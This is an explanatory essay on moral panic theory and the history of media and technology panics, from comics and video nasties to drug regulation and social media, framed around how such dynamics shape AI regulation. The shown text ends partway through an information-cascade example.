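# How moral panic dynamics shape which AI risks get regulated

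## What a moral panic is

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm about a supposed threat to shared values. Anyone who uses the term is also judging that the alarm is out of proportion to the harm. The idea comes from British sociology around 1970. Sociologists use it to explain how people come to see a person, group or thing as a danger to society, and how the alarm sometimes leads to new laws. Lawmakers act on only some of the many risks people attribute to artificial intelligence (AI), and the theory can help explain which ones.

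Most later work goes back to the British reaction to the mods and rockers, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen studied in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). These were two youth styles of the 1960s with different clothes, and mods preferred scooters while rockers preferred motorbikes.

### Clacton, Easter 1964

Clacton is a small resort on the east coast of England where the tougher teenagers of east London used to spend public holidays. Easter 1964 was wet, and Easter Sunday was the coldest for eighty years. There was little to do, and a rumour spread that some cafés were refusing to serve young people. Groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones. Others rode up and down on bikes and scooters, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police, short-staffed and unprepared, made 97 arrests. Only 24 people were charged, about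 a tenth of them with violent offences. The local authority put the damage at £513.

On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* ran the story prominently. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups", and the *Daily Mirror*'s was "Wild Ones Invade Seaside – 97 Arrests". A few days later, the *Mirror*'s assistant editor admitted in conversation that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

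Cohen calls this first stocktaking by the press the "inventory", a word he took from research on how communities respond to floods and tornadoes. He compared the national reports with local papers, court records and what he saw at the resorts, and identified three processes.

Exaggeration is the most obvious of them. Reporters wrote of sieges and screaming mobs, and of "boats" overturned when there had been only one. After a similar weekend at Margate, papers reported that a boy had offered to pay his £75 fine by cheque, which seemed to show that these youths were too rich for fines to matter. Three days later the boy admitted that he had no bank account, but Cohen still heard the cheque story at a magistrates' conference in 1968.

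Journalists also made predictions. They took it for granted in nearly every report that the trouble would come back, and they asked teenagers about their plans for the next holiday. When nothing happened, they reported that too. In 1966 a Brighton paper put the subheading "Violence" over a report that there had been none.

Symbolisation took longer and happened in steps. The word "mod" came to mean a delinquent, then a haircut or a fur-collared anorak came to mean "mod", and eventually the anorak alone could provoke hostility. By then the mods and rockers had become what Cohen calls folk devils. A folk devil is the person, group or thing that people blame for the threat during a moral panic.

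The link between each process and tougher policing is fairly easy to trace. People who believe that a gang is vicious will accept harsh measures against it. A chief constable who expects a repeat prepares for one, and officers who think they can recognise an offender by his coat will act before he has done anything. Police overtime in Brighton for the next holiday weekend, Whitsun 1964, came to £2,000, about four times the cost of the damage at Clacton. Hastings spent £3,000 in August flying in and feeding reinforcements. Officers stopped scooter riders to inspect their licences, put groups of teenagers on trains out of town and, in Southend, took away their belts. At Brighton in Easter 1965 they made more than 110 arrests, the great majority for obstruction or threatening behaviour that, in Cohen's view, the police activity had provoked. The courts became tougher too. A Margate magistrate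 imposed fines of £50 and £75 when a sample of those charged there took home about £11 a week.

Cohen also argued that the reaction produced some of the behaviour it condemned. At Clacton the main rivalry was between Londoners and locals; the split between mods and rockers hardened later, partly because of the publicity. In his introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen himself named the link between panics and folk devils as the book's weakest, and called the idea that media coverage amplifies deviance "thin". His findings about the press and police are better supported, because he could check them against counts and costs.

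### Five criteria

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into something closer to a checklist in *Moral Panics*, first published in 1994. David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, treats their book as the standard text and summarises its five criteria, each of which suggests a test.

1. Concern: some reported event or conduct makes people anxious. An observer can check whether poll answers, news coverage, petitions and bills on the subject have risen above their earlier level.
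2. Hostility: people turn the anxiety against someone. The test is whether reports and speeches describe a type, and pin on the whole type what a few members did. The Margate magistrate's talk of "vermin" and "sawdust Caesars" passes easily.
3. Consensus: the reaction is broad and unified. Here one looks at people who normally disagree, such as rival parties or newspapers with different readers, and asks whether they describe the threat in the same terms. Garland thinks this has become rarer since the 1960s, because there are more outlets, more experts willing to contradict the alarm, and folk devils who answer back.
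4. Disproportionality: the claims outrun the harm. The obvious test is to set what people say against the best available count, as Cohen did with the £513. That works for damage already done. It works much less well for a threat that has not yet arrived, and scholars dispute whether anyone can measure the gap objectively at all.
5. Volatility: the alarm comes suddenly and can go as suddenly. Coverage plotted over time should show a spike. Cohen regards a "permanent moral panic" as a contradiction in terms. At Whitsun 1966 the Clacton police had special radios for their mods and rockers patrol, and used them to help two lost little boys.

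Garland adds two features that he thinks the list leaves out. The reaction has a moral side, usually with much national soul-searching, and people treat the incident as a symptom of something larger. His example is a run of London shootings in early 2007 that killed five people. Alan Duncan, an opposition spokesman, responded by listing Britain's failings, including burglary, binge drinking, asthma and the shortage of organ donors.

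The criteria help an observer recognise a panic, but they do not explain why one horror sets off a panic and another does not. Cohen's comparison of two British murders from 1993 is more useful for that. Panic followed immediately after two ten-year-old boys killed the toddler James Bulger. The reaction was slower when a group of white youths killed Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, and it never grew into a full panic, even though a judicial inquiry eventually found institutional racism in the police. Cohen attributes the difference to three things the Lawrence case lacked. It had no suitable enemy, because attention moved from the killers to the police, who had the power to deny or play down the charge. It had no suitable victim, meaning someone the wider public could imagine being. There was also no agreement that the wrong extended beyond the case into wider society.

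### Who drives a panic

Researchers have offered three main accounts of who starts moral panics: the general public, elites, or organised interest groups in between. Each account implies something different about the law that follows.

On the first account, the public is already afraid, and politicians and editors only voice that fear. *The Idea of Moral Panic* (David, Rohloff and colleagues) attributes to Goode and Ben-Yehuda the view that panics are as likely to start in popular hysteria as in manipulation from above. If so, laws would follow public opinion. Politicians of every party would back them, and they would target whatever people already fear, in a form voters can see, such as heavier sentences. Meeting public demand would matter more than whether the laws work, and enforcement would slacken once people started worrying about something else.

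The best-known elite account is *Policing the Crisis* (1978), in which the cultural theorist Stuart Hall and his colleagues examined the British alarm over "mugging" earlier in that decade. They argued that police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors described street robbery "with one voice" as new and rapidly growing, beyond what a sober reading of the facts could support. The folk devil was the young black man in the inner city. They argued that the panic drew attention away from a wider political crisis and won public consent for a more coercive state. Hall and his colleagues accepted that the press, the courts and ministers had different interests, and much of the book explains how they came to tell the same story without conspiring. In 1986 the criminologist P. J. Waddington criticized their handling of the robbery figures and their view of how people ought to respond to violent crime.

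If elites drive a moral panic, it should produce a law that expands state power, burdens people with little influence, and stays in force after the alarm fades. It should also spare the powerful. The media scholar Chas Critcher, whose position David and colleagues contrast with Cohen's, argues that there could be no serious moral panic about bankers, even after the 2008 crash, because they are too deeply embedded in the existing order.

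The third account focuses on trade associations, police forces, charities, professional bodies and media companies. Its central figure is the moral entrepreneur, a campaigner, official or expert who works to get a moral concern written into rules. The term comes from the American sociologist Howard Becker. Moral entrepreneurs' motives vary a lot. Garland cites research on acid house record producers who tried to provoke a panic about the drug Ecstasy to sell records. If this account is right, the law will resemble what the winning group wanted before the incident, and will often give that group a role or a budget. Groups without access to lawmakers will get nothing, however loudly they campaign.

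None of the three fits the events of 1964 to 1966 very well by itself. In one resort, Cohen placed public opinion somewhere between apathy and the punitive extreme, which is milder than a grass-roots panic requires. There is little sign of direction from above either. The Mayor of Margate, for example, complained that the press had made too much of "a comparatively few witless hooligans". Hoteliers and shopkeepers campaigned hardest but achieved the least. One hotel owner, whom Cohen calls Geoffrey Blake, filled a hall with some four hundred people, who were most enthusiastic about bringing back the birch. Councillors in another resort voted by roughly forty to ten for forced work schemes. Neither campaign changed the law. Cohen holds that making a new rule takes values to appeal to, someone enterprising enough to push for it, and power or access to power, and the resorts had too little power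 or access to it.

Two days after the trouble at Clacton that Easter Sunday, the government published a bill to punish possession of amphetamines and similar drugs with fines of up to £200, six months in prison, or both. Officials had drafted it well before then, but newspapers presented it as a response to Clacton. Its supporters defended it with images of drug-crazed mods, although Cohen found little evidence of drug use there. In this case the panic increased support for a measure that officials had already prepared. Most of the tougher policing required no new law, because officers stretched their existing powers.

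### Media panics

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner uses the term "media panic" for a moral panic about a new medium or technology, usually one used by young people. In her description, adults conduct the debate and children are its subject. The tone is emotional, and speakers treat the medium as simply good or, more often, simply bad. Many of the speakers, such as teachers, librarians and academics, have a professional stake in the debate. The press both provokes the debate and provides a place for it. A media panic also tends to unfold like a story, starting with a single shocking case, peaking with some public or professional intervention, and ending when the problem appears to have been settled.

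The Bulger murder shows how quickly a medium can become a folk devil. The trial judge said that violent videos might partly explain the murder. Newspapers then reported that the father of one of the killers had rented the horror film *Child's Play 3*. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies of the film. Four months later, Cohen recounts, a senior police officer disclosed that checks on the families' homes and rental records had found neither that film nor anything like it.

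### A judgement as well as a description

People in a moral panic do not think they are in one. The label nearly always comes from outsiders, and Garland describes it as carrying "a certain aggression" towards the people it describes. Those who use it claim both that people said and did certain things and that they should have reacted less. Evidence can settle most of the first claim, but the second depends on some idea of what an appropriate reaction would have been, and Garland points out that writers on moral panics rarely state their idea of one.

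He traces the dismissive use of the term to the people who coined it. They were young sociologists of the 1960s who often felt closer to the drug takers and scooter riders they studied than to the police, and they told respectable society to relax. That advice was reasonable for cannabis and broken deckchairs but less so for robbery. By the 1980s some left-wing criminologists had turned against using the idea dismissively, including Jock Young, who was possibly the first to use the phrase "moral panic" in print.

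A moral panic can concern a real harm, because the term describes the size and form of the reaction, not how much harm there is.

The historian Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that fears of one menace after another were overblown, and he set out to show the same of child pornography on the web. He instead found a substantial problem that the public had neglected, which he described in a 2001 book. Sympathy for victims can also keep scholars from calling a reaction a moral panic. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a journalist interviewed several specialists in moral panics. They agreed that the American reaction matched most of the model but declined to use the term. Garland suspects that they thought it fitted but felt it would be indecent to say so when so many people had died. Within a few years, other writers were applying it freely.

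Some sociologists also limit "moral panic" to threats to a moral code. They classify fears of nuclear accidents, climate change or disease separately as risk, where people argue over material danger and contested science. Garland accepts the distinction but thinks people exaggerate it, since disputes that begin with a danger to health often end as disputes about how others live. Cohen drew the line slightly differently. He did not consider the scare over mad cow disease a moral panic, and thought it would have become one only if people had come to see taking the risk as primarily a moral wrong.

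For law, the most important limit of the concept is that a law that follows a panic may owe more to the harm than to the panic. Panics do have lasting effects, and Garland cites the political scientist James Morone's argument that outcries over alcohol, the sex trade and drugs built up a good part of the American state. British fears of satanic ritual abuse in the early 1990s seem to have been entirely delusional, so the resulting prosecutions can't be explained without the panic. Ordinary child abuse, by contrast, is real and common. An outcry may have forced it onto the political agenda, but Garland argues that once people could see it, they would have condemned it and tried to control it even without the exaggeration.

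## How earlier media panics became law

American comics, British horror videos, internet pornography and video games each set off a media panic between the 1940s and the 1990s, and each panic ended in a statute or an industry code. Britain still has its statute on videos. In the United States, comics publishers and game makers wrote their own codes to keep Congress from legislating. The only federal statute to come out of these panics covered internet indecency, and courts struck down its main provisions within a year and a half.

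### Comics

After the Second World War, American parents, teachers and police chiefs worried about juvenile delinquency, and crime and horror comics were cheap, lurid and widely sold. No single incident started the alarm over comics. In *The Uncanny Adventures of (I Hate) Dr. Wertham* (2016), the comics scholar Carol Tilley puts its peak in 1948 and treats the better-known events of 1954 as the aftermath.

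The chief critic of comic books was Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who treated children at a clinic in Harlem. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), he argued that comics hardened children to violence, glamorised crime and exposed them to sexual themes. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings the same year. One senator asked a publisher whether he sold more crime and horror in a few months than he had ever sold of his Bible stories. The hearing record also contains a psychiatrist's statement that comics were "a distinct influencing factor" in every delinquent or disturbed child studied. Nearly all American children read comics then, so a researcher could have found the same habit in children who were neither delinquent nor disturbed.

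Congress passed no law, but the publishers formed an association and adopted the Comics Code, which required respect for established authority and banned nudity and explicit violence. Dickinson (2026) stresses in *Law Proofing the Future* that they agreed to it only under threat of government regulation. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, an advocacy group for the medium, blames the Code for all but destroying horror, crime and adventure comics (*Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics*, 2013). Superheroes survived with changes. Batman, for example, acquired a love interest, Batwoman, to dispel any suggestion that he and Robin were a couple.

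In 2012, Tilley published what she had found in Wertham's papers at the Library of Congress. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Wertham had changed children's ages, distorted their quotes and left out other causes of their trouble. He presented one boy as four different boys. He told the Senate that he had examined 500 young people a year, but Gizmodo's *How One Man's Lies Almost Destroyed the Comics Industry*, drawing on Tilley's work, reports that the Harlem clinic admitted only about 500 people under 17 in ten years. Another of his cases was a boy who thought Batman might have done with Robin what he himself had done with a younger boy. Wertham recorded in his notes that the boy preferred other comics to *Batman* and that the other boy had previously sexually assaulted him, but he left both facts out of the book, according to ThinkProgress' *Fredric Wertham Cooked His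 Research on Comics for Seduction of the Innocent*.

Outsiders could not properly examine the evidence used to support the Code until the Library of Congress opened those papers in 2010, shortly before the last big publishers dropped the Code in early 2011.

### Video nasties

When home video reached Britain, a cinema film needed a certificate in practice, but anyone could rent out a cassette without one. In 1982 some distributors advertised horror films with very gory covers, most memorably *The Driller Killer*, and newspapers began to write about "video nasties". The papers cast the films and the dealers who stocked them as villains. The Director of Public Prosecutions drew up a list of titles that might be obscene, and 72 films appeared on it at one time or another.

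The evidence offered to Parliament was weak. In 1983, a self-appointed group of politicians and church figures announced that a large share of young children, some only six, had seen a video nasty. The group relied on questionnaires that asked children which titles they had watched. Two psychologists, Guy Cumberbatch and Paul Bates, then gave eleven-year-olds a similar survey that included made-up film titles. About two thirds of the children claimed to have seen one of the made-up films.

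The Video Recordings Act 1984 made it an offence to supply most videos without a certificate from the British Board of Film Classification. Its sponsor, the Conservative MP Graham Bright, told a television interviewer that research would show the films it targeted affected dogs as well as young people. Ten years later, after the Bulger murder and the false story linking *Child's Play 3* to it, Parliament required the Board to pay special regard to the harm a video might cause.

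In 2009 officials discovered that their predecessors had never notified the European Commission of the 1984 Act, as European rules required, so prosecutors could not enforce it. Parliament passed it again in 2010. By then most of the films on the old list were on legal sale, many of them uncut. The age label on the box remained, though hardly anyone now thinks of it as the product of a panic.

### Internet pornography in 1995

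In the summer of 1995, *Time* put "Cyberporn" on its cover, with a drawing of a shocked child at a keyboard. The story was based on a study by Marty Rimm, a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate, that the *Georgetown Law Journal* had published without peer review. The study's most quoted figure was that 83.5 per cent of the digitised images on Usenet newsgroups, the discussion boards of the early internet, were pornographic.

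Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University rebutted the study within days. The percentage described images in a selection of newsgroups, and images were a small part of what people posted there. Much of Rimm's material came from private adult bulletin boards that charged a fee and that a child was unlikely to find by accident. Hoffman and Novak estimated that pornographic pictures were less than half of one per cent of Usenet messages.

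The push for the law began before Rimm's flawed study. Senator James Exon had introduced his proposal months earlier, and carried around a blue folder of printed-out pictures to show colleagues. The Senate approved the proposal 84 to 16 on 14 June, before the *Time* cover appeared. Rimm's figures gave supporters something to cite for a measure that was already advancing, much as Clacton had done for the British drugs bill in 1964.

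The Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996. It criminalized sending "indecent" material to a minor online, or displaying "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it. The Supreme Court struck down both bans in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The terms were vague, and because websites could not reliably check ages, the law would have silenced a great deal of speech that adults had a right to exchange.

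One part of the Act, Section 230, survived. It protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what users post. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, two members of the House who disliked Exon's approach, had written it as an alternative that encouraged websites to moderate content themselves, and Congress put both into the same law. The longest-lasting result of the alarm over online pornography was therefore a legal protection for internet companies that few of those alarmed had asked for.

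The Court has also shifted since then, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Rimm's numbers were wrong in 1995, but that could not show whether children's access to pornography would become a problem serious enough to justify a law once most children carried a phone.

### Video games

The panic over video games began in 1993 with *Mortal Kombat*, in which a winning fighter could tear out the loser's spine, and *Night Trap*, which used filmed actors. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings that December. Critics described *Night Trap* as a game about trapping and killing women, although the player's job was to save them. The senators proposed a federal commission to oversee ratings if the industry did not act. In 1994 the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which still rates games by age.

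Alarm over violent video games returned with the school shootings of the late 1990s. In 2005 California banned selling or renting violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The state relied on psychologists, above all Craig Anderson, whose experiments linked violent games to small increases in aggressive thoughts and behaviour, such as blasting an opponent with louder noise. The Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and minor real-world effects, and that Anderson had found effects of about the same size from cartoons. Scalia also reviewed earlier alarms over dime novels, films, radio dramas and comics, which made the history of media panics part of the Court's reasoning. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, attaching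 a long list of studies and arguing that judges should leave a contested scientific question to the legislature.

Later research has mostly supported the sceptics. In a 2019 study of about a thousand British teenagers, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between violent games and aggressive behaviour. They had published their analysis plan before seeing the results. The private ratings remained, and American shops generally enforce them though no law requires it.

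In both American cases where companies wrote their own code, a threat from Congress was enough to make them do it, and the First Amendment's protection of speech was an obstacle to anything stronger. British members of Parliament faced no such obstacle. The intensity of the alarm seems to be a poor predictor of the kind of rule that followed.

### Why the research starts again

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben asked why researchers start over with each new medium. American households owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared them to chronic alcoholics. Parents today would be very happy for their children to listen to radio plays, but Orben doubts that research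 on radio did much to change parents' attitudes, and people moved on to worrying about television.

She divides the cycle into four stages:

1. Panic creation. A technology takes up more of children's time, and adults connect it with some change that already worries them, such as youth crime or depression. Many assume that a technology acts on everyone in the same way and that society can do little to steer it.
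2. Political outsourcing. Politicians gain attention by standing up for children against an industry, and hand the search for answers to scientists. Orben's example is Estes Kefauver, a senator from Tennessee who made a name for himself in the comics inquiry.
3. Wheel reinvention. Researchers ask whether the new medium as a whole harms children as a whole. After some years they start to separate age groups, kinds of content and reasons for use, and to ask whether troubled children seek the medium out. Then a new device arrives and they go back to the first question.
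4. No progress, new panic. Useful findings come too late for lawmakers, and attention moves to the next technology.

Scientists in other fields build on earlier work, but Orben argues that research restarts in the third stage because this field grew up around a practical worry and has almost no theory of its own. Its findings are about particular objects, such as television or comics, and stop being useful when those objects go out of fashion. She thinks research on what a technology lets people do would carry over better. A study of how children respond to messages from strangers, for example, could apply to several generations of apps. But money and prestige go to whoever studies the technology in the headlines.

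Orben's account only partly supports dismissing new worries, though it is often used that way. If evidence always arrives late, its absence when a law passes doesn't show that the technology is safe. She cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are visible, it is too entrenched to control easily. She finds blanket precaution too extreme because it ignores benefits. She also points out that Wertham argued for it, comparing children to plants that a good gardener sprays before the blight arrives. But she accepts that technology policy may always be something of a gamble.

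### Social media, the live case

It is too early to know how the argument over teenagers and social media will look beside earlier panics. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt point to a rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers, sharpest among girls, that began in several countries in the early 2010s as smartphones spread. Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) brought their case to a very large audience, including many legislators.

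Orben takes the other side of this dispute. She and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and reported in 2019 that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Twenge and Haidt reply that such averages mix television with Instagram and boys with girls, and that the associations are larger for girls who use social media heavily. Their complaint is fair, and it is the kind of refinement Orben describes in her third stage. The larger associations don't show which way the cause runs, however, since unhappy girls may spend more time online. Experiments offer a little evidence on cause. When the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, their well-being improved slightly. But an experiment on individual adults can't capture what happens when a whole school class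 leaves together, and Haidt's case depends heavily on that.

Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major social media platforms, and the rule took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies that fail to take reasonable steps to keep younger children off face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. According to the Australian government, the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by the middle of January 2026. That is roughly two for every Australian aged ten to fifteen, so the law plainly made companies act. The figure does not measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age or borrowed someone else's, or how the law affected sleep, friendships or mental health. Supporters based their case on those last three outcomes, which will take years to measure, with no unaffected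 group of young Australians for comparison.

American states have tried versions of the same idea, and some legislators have since modeled chatbot laws on social media rules. Dickinson notes a side effect in Mississippi, which requires platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the big platforms, stopped operating there, and Mastodon, another small rival, said it lacked the means to comply.

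### The case for legal restraint

Dickinson's article is the strongest recent attempt to turn this history into advice. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church first praised the printing press as a "divine art" and later drew up its Index of Prohibited Books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned of a "brain-rot contagion" from magazines. He concludes that lawmakers should usually leave new technologies to general law, such as the rules on negligence, fraud and defamation, and let judges work out how it applies.

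Dickinson's argument is better than most mockery of old panics because he also explains why a law written in alarm might do damage even when the danger is real. Legislators have to guess where the technology is going, and statutes are hard to change once it has moved on. Large companies can also shape the rules and afford to follow them, while small ones cannot.

Congress aimed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 at hackers who broke into sensitive systems. In 1996 it extended the law to practically any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors and employers could then argue that anyone who broke a workplace computer policy had committed a federal offence. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, when it noted that the reading would criminalize embellishing an online dating profile.

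The elevator is a more awkward example. Early passengers were frightened, and in 1857 a New York department store installed an elevator that customers refused to use. Some of the laws that followed were silly. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men. But early elevators did kill people, and legislators also wrote rules about ropes and brakes. Dickinson admires how courts applied ordinary negligence law to elevators, but his own footnotes include an 1895 case in which Wisconsin's highest court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. New York's highest court removed that obstacle in 1916, in a case about a defective car wheel, and other states gradually followed. Judges did adapt the law, as Dickinson would predict, but injured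 people waited a long time for it.

Dickinson grants that new technology sometimes needs new law. The disagreement is over how often, and the history of drug regulation is a hard test for his position because he uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a warning. He argues that its officials lean too far towards caution because everyone sees the victims when they approve a harmful drug, but nobody can name the people who died waiting when they delay a good one.

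### Two drug disasters

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died.

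No law required Massengill to test the drug for safety. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not have seized it. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

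A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. After the deaths, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it in June 1938. The new law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call the usual account of such events the "tragedy narrative", in which a disaster rouses the public and the public pushes politicians to regulate. Daniel Carpenter's later history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), gives officials a more active role. The agency had wanted the power to approve drugs for years, and its officials tried to shape how the public saw the disaster. Early press reports played it down as something that affected black patients in the South who took the elixir for venereal disease.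 The political scientist Keith Whittington, in "The Conquering Bureaucracy", his review of the book for *Reason*, notes that this was not particularly accurate, since the elixir had sold nationally and for many complaints. Coverage changed when the Secretary of Agriculture circulated photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking it for a sore throat.

Much of this resembles a moral panic. There was a villain, a victim chosen for sympathy, and an agency acting as moral entrepreneur for a law that enlarged its powers. But the danger was as bad as people thought, and the new rule dealt directly with its cause. A few animal tests would have exposed the poison, yet the general law in force in 1937 had not given Massengill enough reason to run them.

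A mass poisoning is not enough by itself to produce a law. In 1930 thousands of Americans lost the use of their legs after drinking "jake", an adulterated ginger extract bought for its alcohol during Prohibition. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* records that a victims' association claiming 30,000 members sought federal compensation without success, and public policy did not change. Neighbours thought the victims had brought it on themselves, and even some of the victims agreed.

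Thalidomide is a less clear success. The sedative caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. By 1962 Kefauver, the senator from the comics hearings, was leading an inquiry into the drug industry, and his reform bill was failing. His staff leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which ran it in July. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments by October. *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee's account in Asterisk based on Carpenter's book, includes Carpenter's description of the Post article as "a carefully timed leak".

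The 1962 law is best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs work. But thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had used the FDA's existing powers to keep it off the market. A 2024 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues on these grounds that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster, and that it has since led to more deaths by keeping useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the law passed.

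"Little or nothing" goes too far. Thalidomide's American licensee had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors as an experimental drug, and some American babies were born with deformities as a result. The 1962 law closed that gap by putting all human testing of new drugs under FDA review for the first time, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* acknowledges, though it was written to criticise the agency. An article in *Asterisk* adds that the demand for proof made randomised trials standard, and that the FDA has in recent years been the fastest drug reviewer in the world. The complaint about delay seems well founded for the 1960s and 1970s and much weaker now. The law's overall effect on the number of lives saved or lost is still disputed, because nobody can count the drugs that companies never developed.

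The 1938 act, at least, is hard to dismiss as foolish alarm. A bill was already in Congress, the cause of the harm was known and the remedy matched it, none of which was true of the comics campaign.

### When scientists raised the alarm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and required the researchers it funded to follow them.

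Public alarm followed the scientists' own. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of monsters coming out of Harvard's laboratories, and the city council imposed a temporary moratorium. The council then asked a board of ordinary residents to spend several months studying the matter. The board recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977, but none passed.

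Officials began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments went on without the feared accidents. In hindsight the early fears look exaggerated, and some of the scientists who signed the letter came to regret it. But the precautions caused only a limited delay, and officials could loosen them without a new act of Congress. Conditions were also unusually favorable, because a few laboratories did the work, most of them depended on the same funder, and hardly any company yet had money at stake.

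### What a list of panics cannot show

People who cite past panics over novels, radio, comics and video games usually want to suggest that the latest alarm is probably exaggerated too. But these examples can't show what share of alarms about new technology proved unfounded, because they were chosen for having turned out to be overreactions. An author could fill a page with them whether nine in ten alarms were mistaken or only one in ten.

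Histories of moral panics rarely include the alarms that proved right, because people remember those as public health issues. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive, and newspapers wrote about "loony gas". Several cities banned the additive. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a prohibition, sales resumed, and Americans breathed lead from car exhausts for another half-century. Observers at the time could easily have mistaken the episode for a technology panic that experts had sensibly calmed.

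Judging afterwards which alarms were justified is also difficult. Orben's account of radio suggests that an alarm can fade without being refuted. A danger may also fail to appear because people took precautions. Elevators, for example, are safe today partly because of rules about brakes.

To estimate a base rate, someone would have to collect alarms as they arose, before anyone knew the outcome, and follow all of them up. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency in 2013, instead gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms about health or the environment. They counted a case as a false alarm only if officials had acted on it and the danger had then proved not to exist, and only four cases met these strict criteria. Four in 88 is not a base rate, because they started with cases that critics had already complained about.

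## Why some harms reach lawmakers and others do not

Whether lawmakers act on an alarm is a separate question from whether it is justified. In 1996 about 100 Americans died in collisions with deer, and the press took little notice. In the same years presidential candidates of both parties talked about abandoned chemical dumps, although one analysis found the risk from them close to negligible. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, attribute the difference to what people hear about.

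The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The shortcut alone can't explain why millions of people come to fear the same thing at the same time. Kuran and Sunstein attribute that to an availability cascade, in which talk about a risk makes it seem more likely, which leads to more talk. It spreads partly through an informational cascade, in which people who know little take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and partly through a reputational cascade, in which people say what they think others want to hear, whatever they privately believe.

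### Learning from other people's alarm

Economists worked out the logic of informational cascades in the early 1990s. The simplest model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), needs only a little arithmetic.

Suppose a chemical spill is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Each resident of the town has one private clue, such as a smell in the basement or a remark by a doctor, and each clue is right 70 per cent of the time. Residents give their conclusions in turn, and each hears the earlier conclusions but not the clues behind them. Anyone left undecided goes by their own clue.

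1. The first resident has an alarming clue, puts the chance of danger at 70 per cent, and says the spill is dangerous.
2. The second also has an alarming clue. Two such clues raise the chance to about 84 per cent, so this resident agrees. A reassuring clue would have cancelled the first one, and the second resident would then have said "harmless". Listeners can therefore work out that both clues were alarming.
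3. The third has a reassuring clue. It cancels one of the two alarming ones and leaves the other, so the chance of danger is still 70 per cent: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, divided by the sum of that and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7. The third resident joins in.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have said the same thing with either clue. The fourth is therefore in the third's position, and so is everyone who speaks later.

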